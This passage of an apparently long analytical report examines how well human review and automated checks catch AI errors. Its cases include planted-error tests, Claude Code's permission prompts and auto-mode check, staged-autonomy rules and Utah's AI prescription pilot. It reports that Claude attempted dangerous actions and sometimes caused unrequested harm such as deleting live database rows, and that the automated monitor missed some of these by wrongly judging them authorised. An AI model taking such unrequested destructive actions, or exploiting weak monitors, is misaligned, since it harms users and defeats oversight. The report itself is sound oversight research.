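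The researchers then had a radiologist and two trainee radiologists grade the X-rays again. The three worked separately and saw neither the old labels nor the AI's answers. They used a standard scale from 0 to 4, where 0 means no arthritis, 1 is doubtful, and 2 or more means arthritis. They agreed poorly at first, with a kappa of 0.18 on the five grades and 0.38 on whether the knee had arthritis. After meeting to settle their differences, they graded 23 of the 50 images as doubtful.

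The AI's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against the old labels. Accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8% when measured against the panel's grades on the 27 images that were not doubtful. This smaller gain was not statistically significant on the study's main test, but it was on two others.

The gain shrank mainly because the doubtful images dropped out, and Baltay and colleagues do not claim that the panel showed the old labels to be wrong. On the 27 clear images, the gain was also small when measured by the old labels. On the 23 doubtful ones, again by the old labels, seeing the AI's answer moved students from a wrong answer to a right one 116 times and from right to wrong 26 times. The AI had learned from labels in the same collection, so much of its apparent help came from moving students towards that collection's labels for knees that the panel could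 not classify.

The panel may not be right either. Its members graded the knees as more arthritic, on average, than the old labels did, and another three readers might have drawn the line elsewhere. The study is also small, and high-school students are a long way from clinical staff. For an audit, though, its most useful lesson concerns the AI's own error rate, which depends heavily on what one does with the doubtful images:

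| Reference standard | AI errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old labels | 15 of 50 | 30% |
| Panel, leaving out doubtful images | 6 of 27 | 22% |
| Panel, counting doubtful images as healthy | 15 of 50 | 30% |
| Panel, counting doubtful images as arthritic | 20 of 50 | 40% |

The expert in the Redgrave test was also less certain than his blind verdicts alone would suggest. After the blind judging, the researchers showed him the AI's reasoning on 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant. He changed his mind on 10 and called another 6 borderline. Cameron notes that the AI may have corrected him or merely persuaded him, and that nobody can tell which without a second expert. The researchers did not test whether the AI's reasoning would also change his mind about any of the 73 documents he had marked relevant. An office that lets its auditors reconsider should keep their blind verdicts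 as the main result and report the changes separately.

The office should also have two auditors judge some of the same cases. If they disagree with each other on 8% of claims, the AI disagreeing with one of them on 5% doesn't suggest that it does the job worse than they do. Auditors also need to be able to answer "unclear". If they find 3% of proposals plainly wrong and another 4% unclear, the office can report an error rate between 3% and 7%, and the manager can work out whether checking one claim in ten would still be worthwhile at 7%.

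## Planted errors that measure whether reviewers notice

The blind audit of 1,000 claims found only 50 mistakes on which to judge the claims office's reviewers. The office can get mistakes more quickly by planting them. It takes claims with a known right answer, changes the AI's proposal to a wrong one and puts them in the queue with the rest. The share that reviewers override estimates the detection rate, d, but not the AI's error rate, because the office chose how many errors to plant.

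Suppose the office plants 200 wrong proposals in a month and staff stop 32 of them. The estimated catch rate is 16%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 21%. At five minutes each, the extra checks take staff about 17 hours, plus the time to prepare the claims. A blind audit would have to cover about 4,000 claims to find 200 of the AI's own mistakes. At half an hour per claim, that would take 2,000 hours.

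The office has to remove every planted claim before the decision takes effect, or it will refuse people money it owes them. It also has to leave these claims out of its override count, which would otherwise rise from 100 to 132 and make the AI look worse than it is. It should plant some correct proposals too, because a reviewer who rejected everything would stop every planted error.

### Threat images in airport luggage

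The best-known version of this test is at airports, where software projects fictional guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags. A screener who reports one learns at once that it was not real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that, at many airports, EU rules require screeners who catch too few of these images to retrain and pass a test before returning to work. At the European airport they studied, screeners caught 88% of the images.

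That figure is a good guide to how screeners would handle a real gun only if the images look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged that 34% of the airport's images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected onto bags.

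Suppose the screeners caught every unrealistic image because it looked wrong. Out of every 100 images, they would have caught all 34 unrealistic ones and 54 of the other 66. Their detection rate for realistic threats would then be 82% instead of 88%, which is a fairly small correction. A bigger worry, which Riz à Porta and colleagues raise as a possible security problem, is that screeners might learn to look for signs of projection instead of weapons.

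US airports use the same method. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that airports had sent the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) incomplete results every year from 2009 to 2014, and that TSA had not analysed the results nationally. TSA did so in 2017 and concluded that the planted images kept screeners alert but were of little use for designing their training.

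The TSA also runs covert tests, in which role players carry prohibited items through a checkpoint. These are more realistic, since the item is physically there and the whole checkpoint can find it. But in 2015 the agency decided that past results from one of its two covert programmes were unreliable and that the pass rates were probably too high. It then hired a contractor to run independent tests. The claims office would also be wise to have somebody outside the review team plant the errors, because a supervisor who wants good scores can plant easy ones.

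### Rare errors are easier to miss

Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people are better at finding things that turn up often. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30% (reported in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). The effect can be larger for very rare items. In a game with 78 kinds of illegal item to find, players spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*).

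People might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling a target from its surroundings, or because they want more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, but not reliably worse at recognising one. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts in willingness, so the pooled figure may be too high. The finding is mildly encouraging for an office with a low detection rate, because its reviewers may be able to recognise more errors than they report.

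*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets help people find the targets that weren't planted. Students searched screens of similar shapes for a T or an O. In one experiment, the researchers added 50 screens with a planted target to 150 ordinary ones, which doubled the share of screens with a target from 20% to 40%. Detection of targets on the ordinary screens rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

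The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When every planted target was the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other. If the claims office planted only wrong amounts, its staff might not get better at noticing wrongful refusals. The office would also learn only how well they catch wrong amounts, and the emissions experiment showed that detection can vary a lot between kinds of error. Mistakes found in earlier blind audits are probably the best models for planted ones, because the AI actually made them.

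Caruso and colleagues found that the rare-target effect was larger when researchers told people after every trial whether they had been right. Most of those messages confirm that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on planted targets and recommend it especially for those that people miss, although planting targets also improved detection without feedback. An office would therefore probably do better to show reviewers the planted errors they missed than to confirm every correct approval.

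If staff can't tell planted errors from real ones, the measured detection rate should apply to both, but only while the planting goes on. In the claims office, 200 planted errors would raise the share of wrong proposals from 5% to about 7%, which may not matter much. If the AI made only 10 mistakes in 10,000 claims, the same 200 would make wrong proposals about 20 times as common. Staff might then catch 40% of errors during the test and far fewer afterwards. So the test distorts vigilance most when the AI is very reliable, which is also when a manager most wants to cut review.

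The office could spread a few planted errors over many months to disturb the work less. Or it could plant them permanently, as airports do, and treat the extra vigilance as part of the review. But planted errors may not make reviewers more vigilant. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but the students in their study rarely raised false alarms anyway. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did no better than having a second person read the images.

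### Claude Code's permission prompts

The clearest example of using planted errors to decide whether people should keep reviewing an AI comes from software. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask permission before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. It described the problem as "approval fatigue" and offered an alternative, auto mode, in which another AI model checks the riskier actions in the user's place.

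By August the approval rate was 97%. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would use the automated check unless users chose otherwise. In October the company extended this default to most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic took the 97% approval rate as a sign that people were not reading Claude Code's prompts. A manager who reasoned like the one in the claims office would have taken it as proof that Claude Code rarely does anything dangerous. Anthropic accepted that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, but thought such a high rate suggested that people were clicking by reflex. It pointed out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to object to some things. It also reported that 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or told Claude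 Code to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer.

None of these figures proves that users were inattentive. Users may reject a sensible plan because they want the program to work differently, but they have little reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder. If 97% of commands were unobjectionable, a user who read every one carefully would approve 97%. To find out whether users were paying attention, Anthropic needed some commands that users should have refused.

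Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a study they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, and the vendor recorded the tester's choice. Anthropic then ran its automated check on the same commands.

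The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the check stopped 937 (89%). Both stopped 137, the check alone stopped 800, the testers alone stopped 6, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, people and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The check alone would have stopped 89.0%, so human approval added 0.6 percentage points in this test.

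That is less than we would expect from the testers' own detection rate. If they had been equally likely to stop any dangerous command, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 that the check missed, but they stopped 6. Most of the commands they noticed were ones the check would have blocked anyway, so a reviewer's overall detection rate can be a poor guide to what the reviewer adds to another safeguard.

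Given these figures, a company would understandably drop the prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, people would have to read about 175,000 prompts to stop one more dangerous command with the check already in place. That would take about 240 hours at five seconds a prompt.

But the figures support ending human approval only if the check replaces it. Without any check, all 143 commands the testers stopped would have gone through. The test is also evidence only that this review adds little, not that Claude Code seldom proposes something dangerous.

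### From testers to users

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each session contained only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but part of it may also be that testers who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth.

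The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. Users with a real project at stake might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, unlike users at home, and dangerous commands may be rarer in real use than one per session. It is hard to say whether 13.6% is too low or too high for everyday use.

The choice of commands is a more serious limitation for judging what people add. The commands were clearly dangerous, so both people and the check presumably recognised them more easily than the borderline cases that come up in practice. Anthropic's March account gives some idea of how the check handles those cases. An earlier version missed about 9 (17%) of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions at the company. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be roughly 8% to 30%, so this result doesn't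 contradict the 11% the check missed in August.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. Users have an advantage in judging authorisation because they know what they meant. Some of the 52 cases were in the collection because an employee had refused the action. The August test largely removed this advantage by giving people obviously bad commands in somebody else's project. If the check misses 17% of dangerous actions and users would stop half of those, human approval would add 8.5 percentage points to the share of dangerous actions stopped, instead of 0.6.

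Anthropic also sells Claude Code, which is more useful when sessions run longer without interruption. The vendor recorded the testers' choices, but Anthropic commissioned the study and compared the testers with its own check. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that a moderate bias in the design probably wouldn't reverse it for commands of this kind. The 0.6-point figure is much less certain because it depends on six commands.

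The test also doesn't measure other uses of the prompts. Suppose again that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users stop 13.6% of those. In 10,000 prompts, they would stop one or two dangerous commands, but at a 3% rejection rate they would refuse about 300 commands in total. Nearly all of their refusals would therefore have some other purpose, such as steering Claude towards a better way to do the job. Some of that steering may be valuable, and the automated check doesn't replace it. In March the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it was screening for danger, not for clumsy solutions.

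### Comparing flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

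Comparing real sessions avoids the test's artificial setting, but it is weaker evidence about which kind of review works better. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in how risky their projects were, whereas in the planted test people and the check judged the same commands.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If each mode had 100,000 sessions and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual ones, 6.3% of those would be 63 harmful sessions. If the systems flagged 3,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because those were longer and contained more to flag, 2.4% would be 72. Auto mode would then have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. The real numbers may well favour auto mode, but comparing harm in the two modes would require knowing how many sessions each had and how many the systems flagged.

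Anthropic claims that users of auto mode on its business plans complete about 25% more code changes. This claim has a similar problem, since busy teams may have been more likely to switch it on.

### Replacing reviewers or repairing review

In August, Anthropic still advised users to personally review high-stakes changes Claude makes to live systems. In March it had said that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of such systems. This advice is consistent with the arithmetic, because 240 hours of clicking is too much to prevent a nuisance but may be worth it to save a company's database. But the advice only works if people are careful when it matters, and the testers mostly missed commands that were clearly dangerous.

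Users may judge prompts better when they see fewer of them, because someone who sees three a day can give each more thought than someone who sees 300. If the check handles routine commands and leaves the doubtful ones to people, bad commands will also make up a larger share of what people see. Claude Code does something like this by returning to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. But nobody has used planted errors to show that users then do well, and a user who hasn't followed the session may struggle to judge what went wrong.

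Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, argues for taking people out of repeated approvals altogether. In an interview quoted in Hembree's *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (2026), he says that people repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions start well but are soon doing "a poor job". Amazon's alternative is to limit what each agent may do, use automated safeguards, log its actions and hold a named person responsible for the results. Hembree finds the argument plausible but notes that Amazon sells AI agents, which are worth less if a person must approve every step.

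Making a developer answer for an agent gives them a reason to restrict it beforehand, but doesn't by itself stop a bad command, and a log only helps to explain a deleted database afterwards. The case for replacement therefore depends on how good the automated safeguards are, and an organisation has to test those as well. Anthropic could make its comparison because it ran the check on the commands that people saw. A claims office with no alternative check can't make such a comparison with its reviewers' 16%.

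Mitchell and colleagues want to improve review when reviewers miss planted errors. They suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, move to other work or be retrained. They also recommend that organisations reserve approvals for decisions that need human judgement, group related actions so that people can assess them together, and drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. They say reviewers should regularly do the underlying work without AI to keep the skills they need to judge it. They reject the idea that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results to read, while people using an agent have to authorise actions as its plan unfolds.

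*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) also favours testing reviewers over assuming that they are in control. It uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer appears to be in charge but cannot in practice judge independently. On this view, a detection rate of 13.6% partly reflects the job the reviewers were given. If nobody could do that job well for long, replacing the reviewers with other people without changing the job would only hide the fault.

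The Claude Code figures support some parts of this programme better than others. Even if fatigue explains the whole drop from 17% to 5%, breaks and rotation might only bring a tired user back to 17%, which is still far below 89%. Changing what people review looks more promising, since users reject 39% of plans. But neither that rejection rate nor the 97% figure measures how often users detect errors. To measure that, Anthropic or somebody else could hide a dangerous step in a plan and count how many users find it.

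Any repair also has to help people catch what the check misses. If the testers had stopped half of the 116 commands that the check allowed, the two together would have stopped 94.5% instead of 89.6%. If the testers had only found more of the 937 commands that the check blocked, the combined rate would have stayed at 89.6%. An organisation deciding whether to keep people alongside an automated check should therefore plant errors that have already got through the check.

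There is little evidence from working organisations on either side. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that research on overseeing AI is mostly conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. The Claude Code test is also artificial, and Mitchell and colleagues draw their proposals from earlier research but do not test the whole set in a workplace. They acknowledge that planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the scores to judge staff instead of supporting them. If the scores decided reviewers' pay, reviewers would also have a strong reason to learn what planted errors look like.

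An office can use planted errors to find out whether repair is realistic before it commits to either course. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends also measuring how many planted errors reviewers catch without the AI's help. Suppose the claims staff stop 16% of planted errors in their normal work. The office could give them similar files with no AI proposal and as much time as they need. If they then get 80% of those claims right, they know how to do the job, and the office should look at their workload and at how the AI's proposals affect their judgement. If they still get most of them wrong, longer breaks won't help, and the office needs to train them or find a better check.

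## Rules that cut review step by step

Anthropic had results from planted commands to justify changing Claude Code's default. Other companies publish rules that reduce review of an AI's work once reviewers have left enough of it unchanged. These rules turn the claims manager's argument into a procedure, so nobody has to repeat the argument for each cut.

### Ten runs without a correction

Viktor sells an AI "employee" that does office tasks such as posting a weekly summary of sales figures. *When to Let Your AI Employee Act Without Review* (Newlin, 2026), a post on the company's blog, recommends that a person approve every output of a new task until it has had "ten runs where nobody had to fix anything". The AI can then post without approval while a person checks one output in five. Correcting a number or a recipient restarts the count, but tidying the formatting does not.

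Ten clean runs are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%, even if the reviewer would have noticed every error. The rule also sets no limit on attempts, so a bad AI can eventually pass by luck. Suppose an AI gets one run in five wrong and its reviewer never changes a correct output. The table shows how long it would take, on average, to reach ten uncorrected runs in a row.

| Detection rate | Runs corrected | Average number of runs before promotion |
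|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 42 |
| 50% | 10% | 19 |
| 16% | 3.2% | 12 |
| 0% | None | 10 |

If the task runs every working day, this AI will move out of full review in about two months under a perfect reviewer and in two weeks under one who never looks, so worse review leads to faster promotion. Newlin warns that reviewing everything forever leads people to approve work without checking it, but those approvals also produce clean runs.

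The spot-checks that follow are better evidence than the approvals, because the reviewer has to trace two numbers back to their source. If a check finds a material error, the task returns to full review and the count restarts. For the AI that is wrong one time in five, an average of four errors would take effect before a check caught one, assuming the checks catch every error they cover. If they catch only half, the average rises to nine.

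Newlin also restarts the count when the task's data source, audience or software changes, even if nothing has gone wrong. External actions that nobody can undo, such as emails to customers, always get full review. Both precautions are sensible, and neither depends on agreement. But the second leaves the riskiest outputs with reviewers who may have got used to clicking approve.

*Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, sets a longer test. Its conditions include accuracy above a set threshold, enough real cases, and no human correction of a serious error during the measurement period. When an AI reviews contracts, lawyers can step back once the "attorney modification rate" is below a threshold and the AI has missed no material obligations. When it rates supplier risk, the signal for stepping back is at least 98% agreement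 with no serious overrides.

Several of these conditions treat reviewers' corrections as a count of the AI's errors. If a lawyer overlooks a missing clause, the modification rate doesn't change, and nobody will list the clause as missed unless someone else finds it. The condition on serious errors even works against careful reviewers, because catching one serious mistake blocks a promotion that would have gone ahead if the lawyer had missed it.

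IDC also calls a sustained fall in the override rate "the strongest available evidence for an automation-readiness decision". But the rate can equally fall because reviewers are getting worse. In IDC's illustration, staff changed only 15 of an AI's 1,240 invoice decisions, all low in value, and the AI's report includes these figures and a request to handle routine cases alone. If those staff caught 16% of the AI's errors, as the claims staff did, the AI made about 94 errors and about 79 took effect. The small size of the 15 corrections is not very reassuring either, since staff may find small errors easier to spot.

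Some of IDC's other signals are better. For computer incidents, it compares the AI's accuracy with a human baseline, and for recruitment it requires an independent bias audit. An organisation could also meet the accuracy condition with a blind sampled audit, and the override trend would then add little.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has applied staged review to medicine. In January 2026, an AI from Doctronic began handling requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Patients answer questions about their health, and the AI either recommends a renewal or passes the request to a physician. Normally only licensed professionals may prescribe, so the state temporarily waived some of its rules.

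The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Both sides signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. Part 3C of Schedule B sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
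| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Some published accounts differ from the signed text. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the first phase as 250 requests in each group of medicines, but the text counts patients across all medicines together. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample, though the text requires physicians to review every decision in that phase. The state can amend the plan in writing, so practice may have changed since it was signed.

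The difference matters because the drug list has at least nine groups. Reviewing 250 requests in each would mean at least 2,250 checks before the AI could act first. With only 250 patients and about 190 drugs, phase one could average little more than one patient per drug. If one patient in 20 needed a blood thinner, phase one would include about 12 such patients. Even if the AI got all 12 right, that would be compatible with an error rate of up to 22% for those drugs.

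As written, the pilot agreement starts each new phase when enough patients have used the service, whatever the rate at which physicians agree with the AI. That rate, called "physician concordance", is a listed benchmark but has no pass mark. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) later added the condition that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two, again without a figure. This lets the state hold the pilot back if physicians agree with the AI 99% of the time but one of the remaining cases is alarming. However, nobody outside can tell in advance which results would count as failure. The state may change or cancel the pilot at any time, but the pilot agreement sets no error rate that would automatically restore full review.

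Each month, Doctronic must report how many requests the AI accepted and how many it denied. For each group, it must also report how many requests physicians reviewed and how often they agreed with the AI. The agreement mentions Doctronic's "in-house licensed physicians", and Fierce Healthcare confirms that the company's physicians did the reviews behind the first results. These physicians had professional licences to protect and were willing to object, but they were not independent of the company being tested, and they were checking recommendations the AI had already made.

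### How 91% became 97%

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations. In the remaining 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

Rechecking only the disagreements can raise this figure but never lower it. If the first physician agrees in a share a of cases, and the second sides with the AI in a share s of the rest, then:

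final agreement = a + (1 − a) × s

Initial agreement (a) is 91% and final agreement is 97%, so the second physician must have sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disagreements (s). Agreement can't fall, because nobody rechecks the 91%. If a third physician reviewed the remaining 3% and sided with the AI equally often, agreement would reach 99%. Even if the physicians tossed coins, agreement would be 50% at first, 75% after a second toss and 87.5% after a third.

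Suppose instead that the second physicians had read every recommendation and also approved 91%. Of those 91 percentage points, 6 come from cases that the first physicians questioned, so the other 85 would have to come from cases that the first physicians approved.

| | Second physician approves | Second physician objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician approves | 85% | 6% | 91% |
| First physician objects | 6% | 3% | 9% |
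| Total | 91% | 9% | 100% |

At least one physician approves 97% of these recommendations, but both approve only 85%. The two figures come from the same physicians' judgements, counted under different rules.

Fierce Healthcare explains the rise to 97% by noting that reviewers can be expected to disagree with each other. Some of the first physicians' objections were therefore probably unnecessary, but some of the approvals were probably too lenient, and rechecking only the objections can't find the lenient approvals.

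According to slides for the medical board in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is roughly true in the invented table, where the two physicians give the same verdict on 88% of cases. To establish it for the real pilot, the state would need second opinions on cases that the first physician had approved. When the first physician had questioned a case, the second agreed with the first only about a third of the time.

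Doctronic's risk ratings have the same gap. About three months into the pilot, the company had rated the cases where its AI and the physicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate" risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state had also received no reports of serious safety incidents. But the ratings would have missed any case where the AI and the physician made the same mistake.

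Such shared mistakes are plausible because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. The AI can consult Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that these records don't reliably include recent test results or hospital notes. A hospital might have stopped a drug last week while the old prescription still looks active. If the patient doesn't mention it, the AI may recommend a renewal and the physician may approve it based on the same incomplete information. Physicians can ask for information they notice is missing, as they did in 9% of cases, but it is harder to ask about a hospital stay that nobody has mentioned.

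### Adjusting a cautious AI

The physicians thought 31% of the AI's referrals to them were overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes state officials as saying that less caution would improve access in the long term, "but we aren't rushing to see that happen".

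Unnecessary referrals do make patients wait for medicine they need and take up physicians' time with simple requests. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would refer 280, about 87 of them unnecessarily. Suppose Doctronic loosened the system so that it approved those 87, but also 20 of the 193 that did need a physician. Doctronic couldn't use the 91% agreement rate to judge these 107 new approvals, because that rate came from cases the old system approved. The 20 mistakes would also be among the harder cases, where a physician reading the AI's notes might be slower to object.

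A change like that should therefore send the AI back to an earlier phase, at least for the kinds of request it affects. Newlin's rule for office tasks would restart the count after a material change, but Utah's agreement has no such rule. TechTarget reports a similar concern from Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, that companies may make significant changes to an AI after it is adopted without facing the same scrutiny again.

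### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the pilot only after it launched. It argued that every refill needs a clinical decision about the dose, side effects and possible drug interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for years.

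The state refused the next day. It said the pilot was "already operating safely" because licensed physicians were reviewing every renewal, and it invited the board to examine the agreement rates as they came in.

That is a good defence of phase one, but it gives little support to phase three. If the pilot is safe because physicians stop bad renewals, an absence of harm while they are reviewing doesn't show what would happen without them. The May memorandum has a similar problem. It recommended encouraging patients to share their medical records, but not requiring it, partly because physicians were reviewing every renewal in phase one. That reason will no longer apply after phase one, when the missing records will matter most.

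The state did tighten the pilot in other ways. The memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed questions about bleeding before each refill, a physician visit after about 90 days and current laboratory results on file. These measures focus physicians' attention where a mistake could do the most harm. Potential harm is a better basis for deciding what to review than overall agreement. The state also set up a joint working group with the board and began an independent review of Doctronic's results.

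Two outside groups objected to the later phases. The American College of Physicians (ACP) urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals without "independently validated evidence" that they are safe and effective. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". ACP's objection is stronger, because independent physicians who judged a random sample every month could learn more about the AI than company physicians who approved every case.

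The sample in phase three would be very small. From January to September, the service received 2,317 requests, or about 257 a month. Even if all of them led to renewals, reviewing 5–10% would mean 13 to 26 cases a month. If reviewers found no errors in the sample, the AI's error rate could still be as high as 21% with 13 cases or 11% with 26. A small service therefore needs a minimum number of cases, although a percentage may be adequate for a large one.

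### The pilot in late 2026

Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills, but physicians were still reviewing every order in July. Seven months after the pilot's launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in phase one.

In October, journalists published data that Doctronic had reported to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, the AI had completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests by the end of September, about a quarter at most, even though it had recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months. The two figures may count different things, since some people presumably abandoned a request or asked for a drug that was not on the list.

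By then, the state was reviewing the results with the help of ten volunteer clinicians, without an official auditor. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI because of safety concerns. If those 13 came from 600 renewals or fewer, the rate of such disagreements was at least 2.2%. It would be lower if they came from a larger group.

Doctronic publicly claimed 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. The 13 cases are more useful to the state than the 97% figure because clinicians can read them and work out what the AI missed. To find mistakes the company's physicians also missed, the volunteers would need to do a blind audit of approved renewals using patients' full records.

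### New prescriptions for acne

Utah has since extended its experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August. Nolla's AI issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of skin treatments. A pilot like this one could require physicians to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for the next 400, and check a weekly sample after that.

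If physicians noticed every error and found none, 100 patients would be enough to conclude that the AI is wrong at most about 3% of the time, compared with 1.2% for Doctronic's first 250. Reviewing only 100 patients may be reasonable because a bad choice of acne cream is usually less dangerous than a bad choice of heart drug. But a new prescription also requires a diagnosis, whereas a renewal is for a drug that a professional has already prescribed.

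A weekly sample could reveal a sudden fault sooner than Doctronic's monthly one, if it included enough patients. But these stages, like Doctronic's phases, would depend on the number of patients handled, and reaching the 500th wouldn't show that the AI had handled them well. Evidence of that would depend on what the reviewers could see and what the state did with their objections.

### Inspection rules in factories

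Manufacturers have loosened checks in stages for decades. Buyers often can't test every screw or syringe in a delivery, so they use acceptance sampling: they test a random sample from each batch and reject the batch if too many items are defective. The international standard ISO 2859-1 has tables for the sample size and the number of defects allowed, and rules for changing both based on a supplier's record.

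Suppose the claims office used the standard's 1999 edition to audit its AI, with each week's roughly 2,300 claims as a batch and a quality limit of 1%. At the usual inspection level, auditors would check 125 random claims and pass the batch if they found no more than three errors. The rules for switching would then be:

| Change | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two failures within five batches or fewer | Still 125 claims, but only two errors allowed |
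| Tightened to normal | Five passes in a row | Three errors allowed again |
| Tightened to a halt | Five failures in total while inspection is tightened | Acceptance stops until the supplier fixes the problem |
| Normal to reduced | Ten batches in a row that would also have passed a stricter limit | Only 50 claims |
| Reduced to normal | One failure | Back to 125 claims |

Inspection can move to the reduced level only if production is also steady and the authority responsible for inspection wants the change. An unexpected interruption in production can end reduced inspection even if no batch has failed. A new version of an AI would likewise be a good reason to end reduced review.

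These rules set in advance what happens after bad results as well as good ones. The claims AI, which is wrong 5% of the time, would fail inspection in about seven weeks out of eight if the auditors were accurate. Inspection would probably tighten by the third week, and the office would have to stop using the AI about five weeks later. Under the manager's plan, the same AI would get less review, because staff had objected to only 1% of its proposals.

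The factory record is more independent mainly because an inspector measures a screw with a gauge and compares the result with the specification, rather than approving a verdict from the machine that made it. Inspectors also take their sample at random from the whole batch. A supplier that inspects its own goods may still be tempted to overlook defects, so a buyer has reason to choose the inspectors or check their work.

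The switching rules can't make up for poor inspection. If the AI got one claim in 20 wrong, and the auditors saw its proposals and noticed only 16% of its errors, they would find about one error in each sample of 125. The AI would pass 98% of the time and qualify for reduced inspection after about 16 weeks on average.

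## Trials that reduce review and count the results

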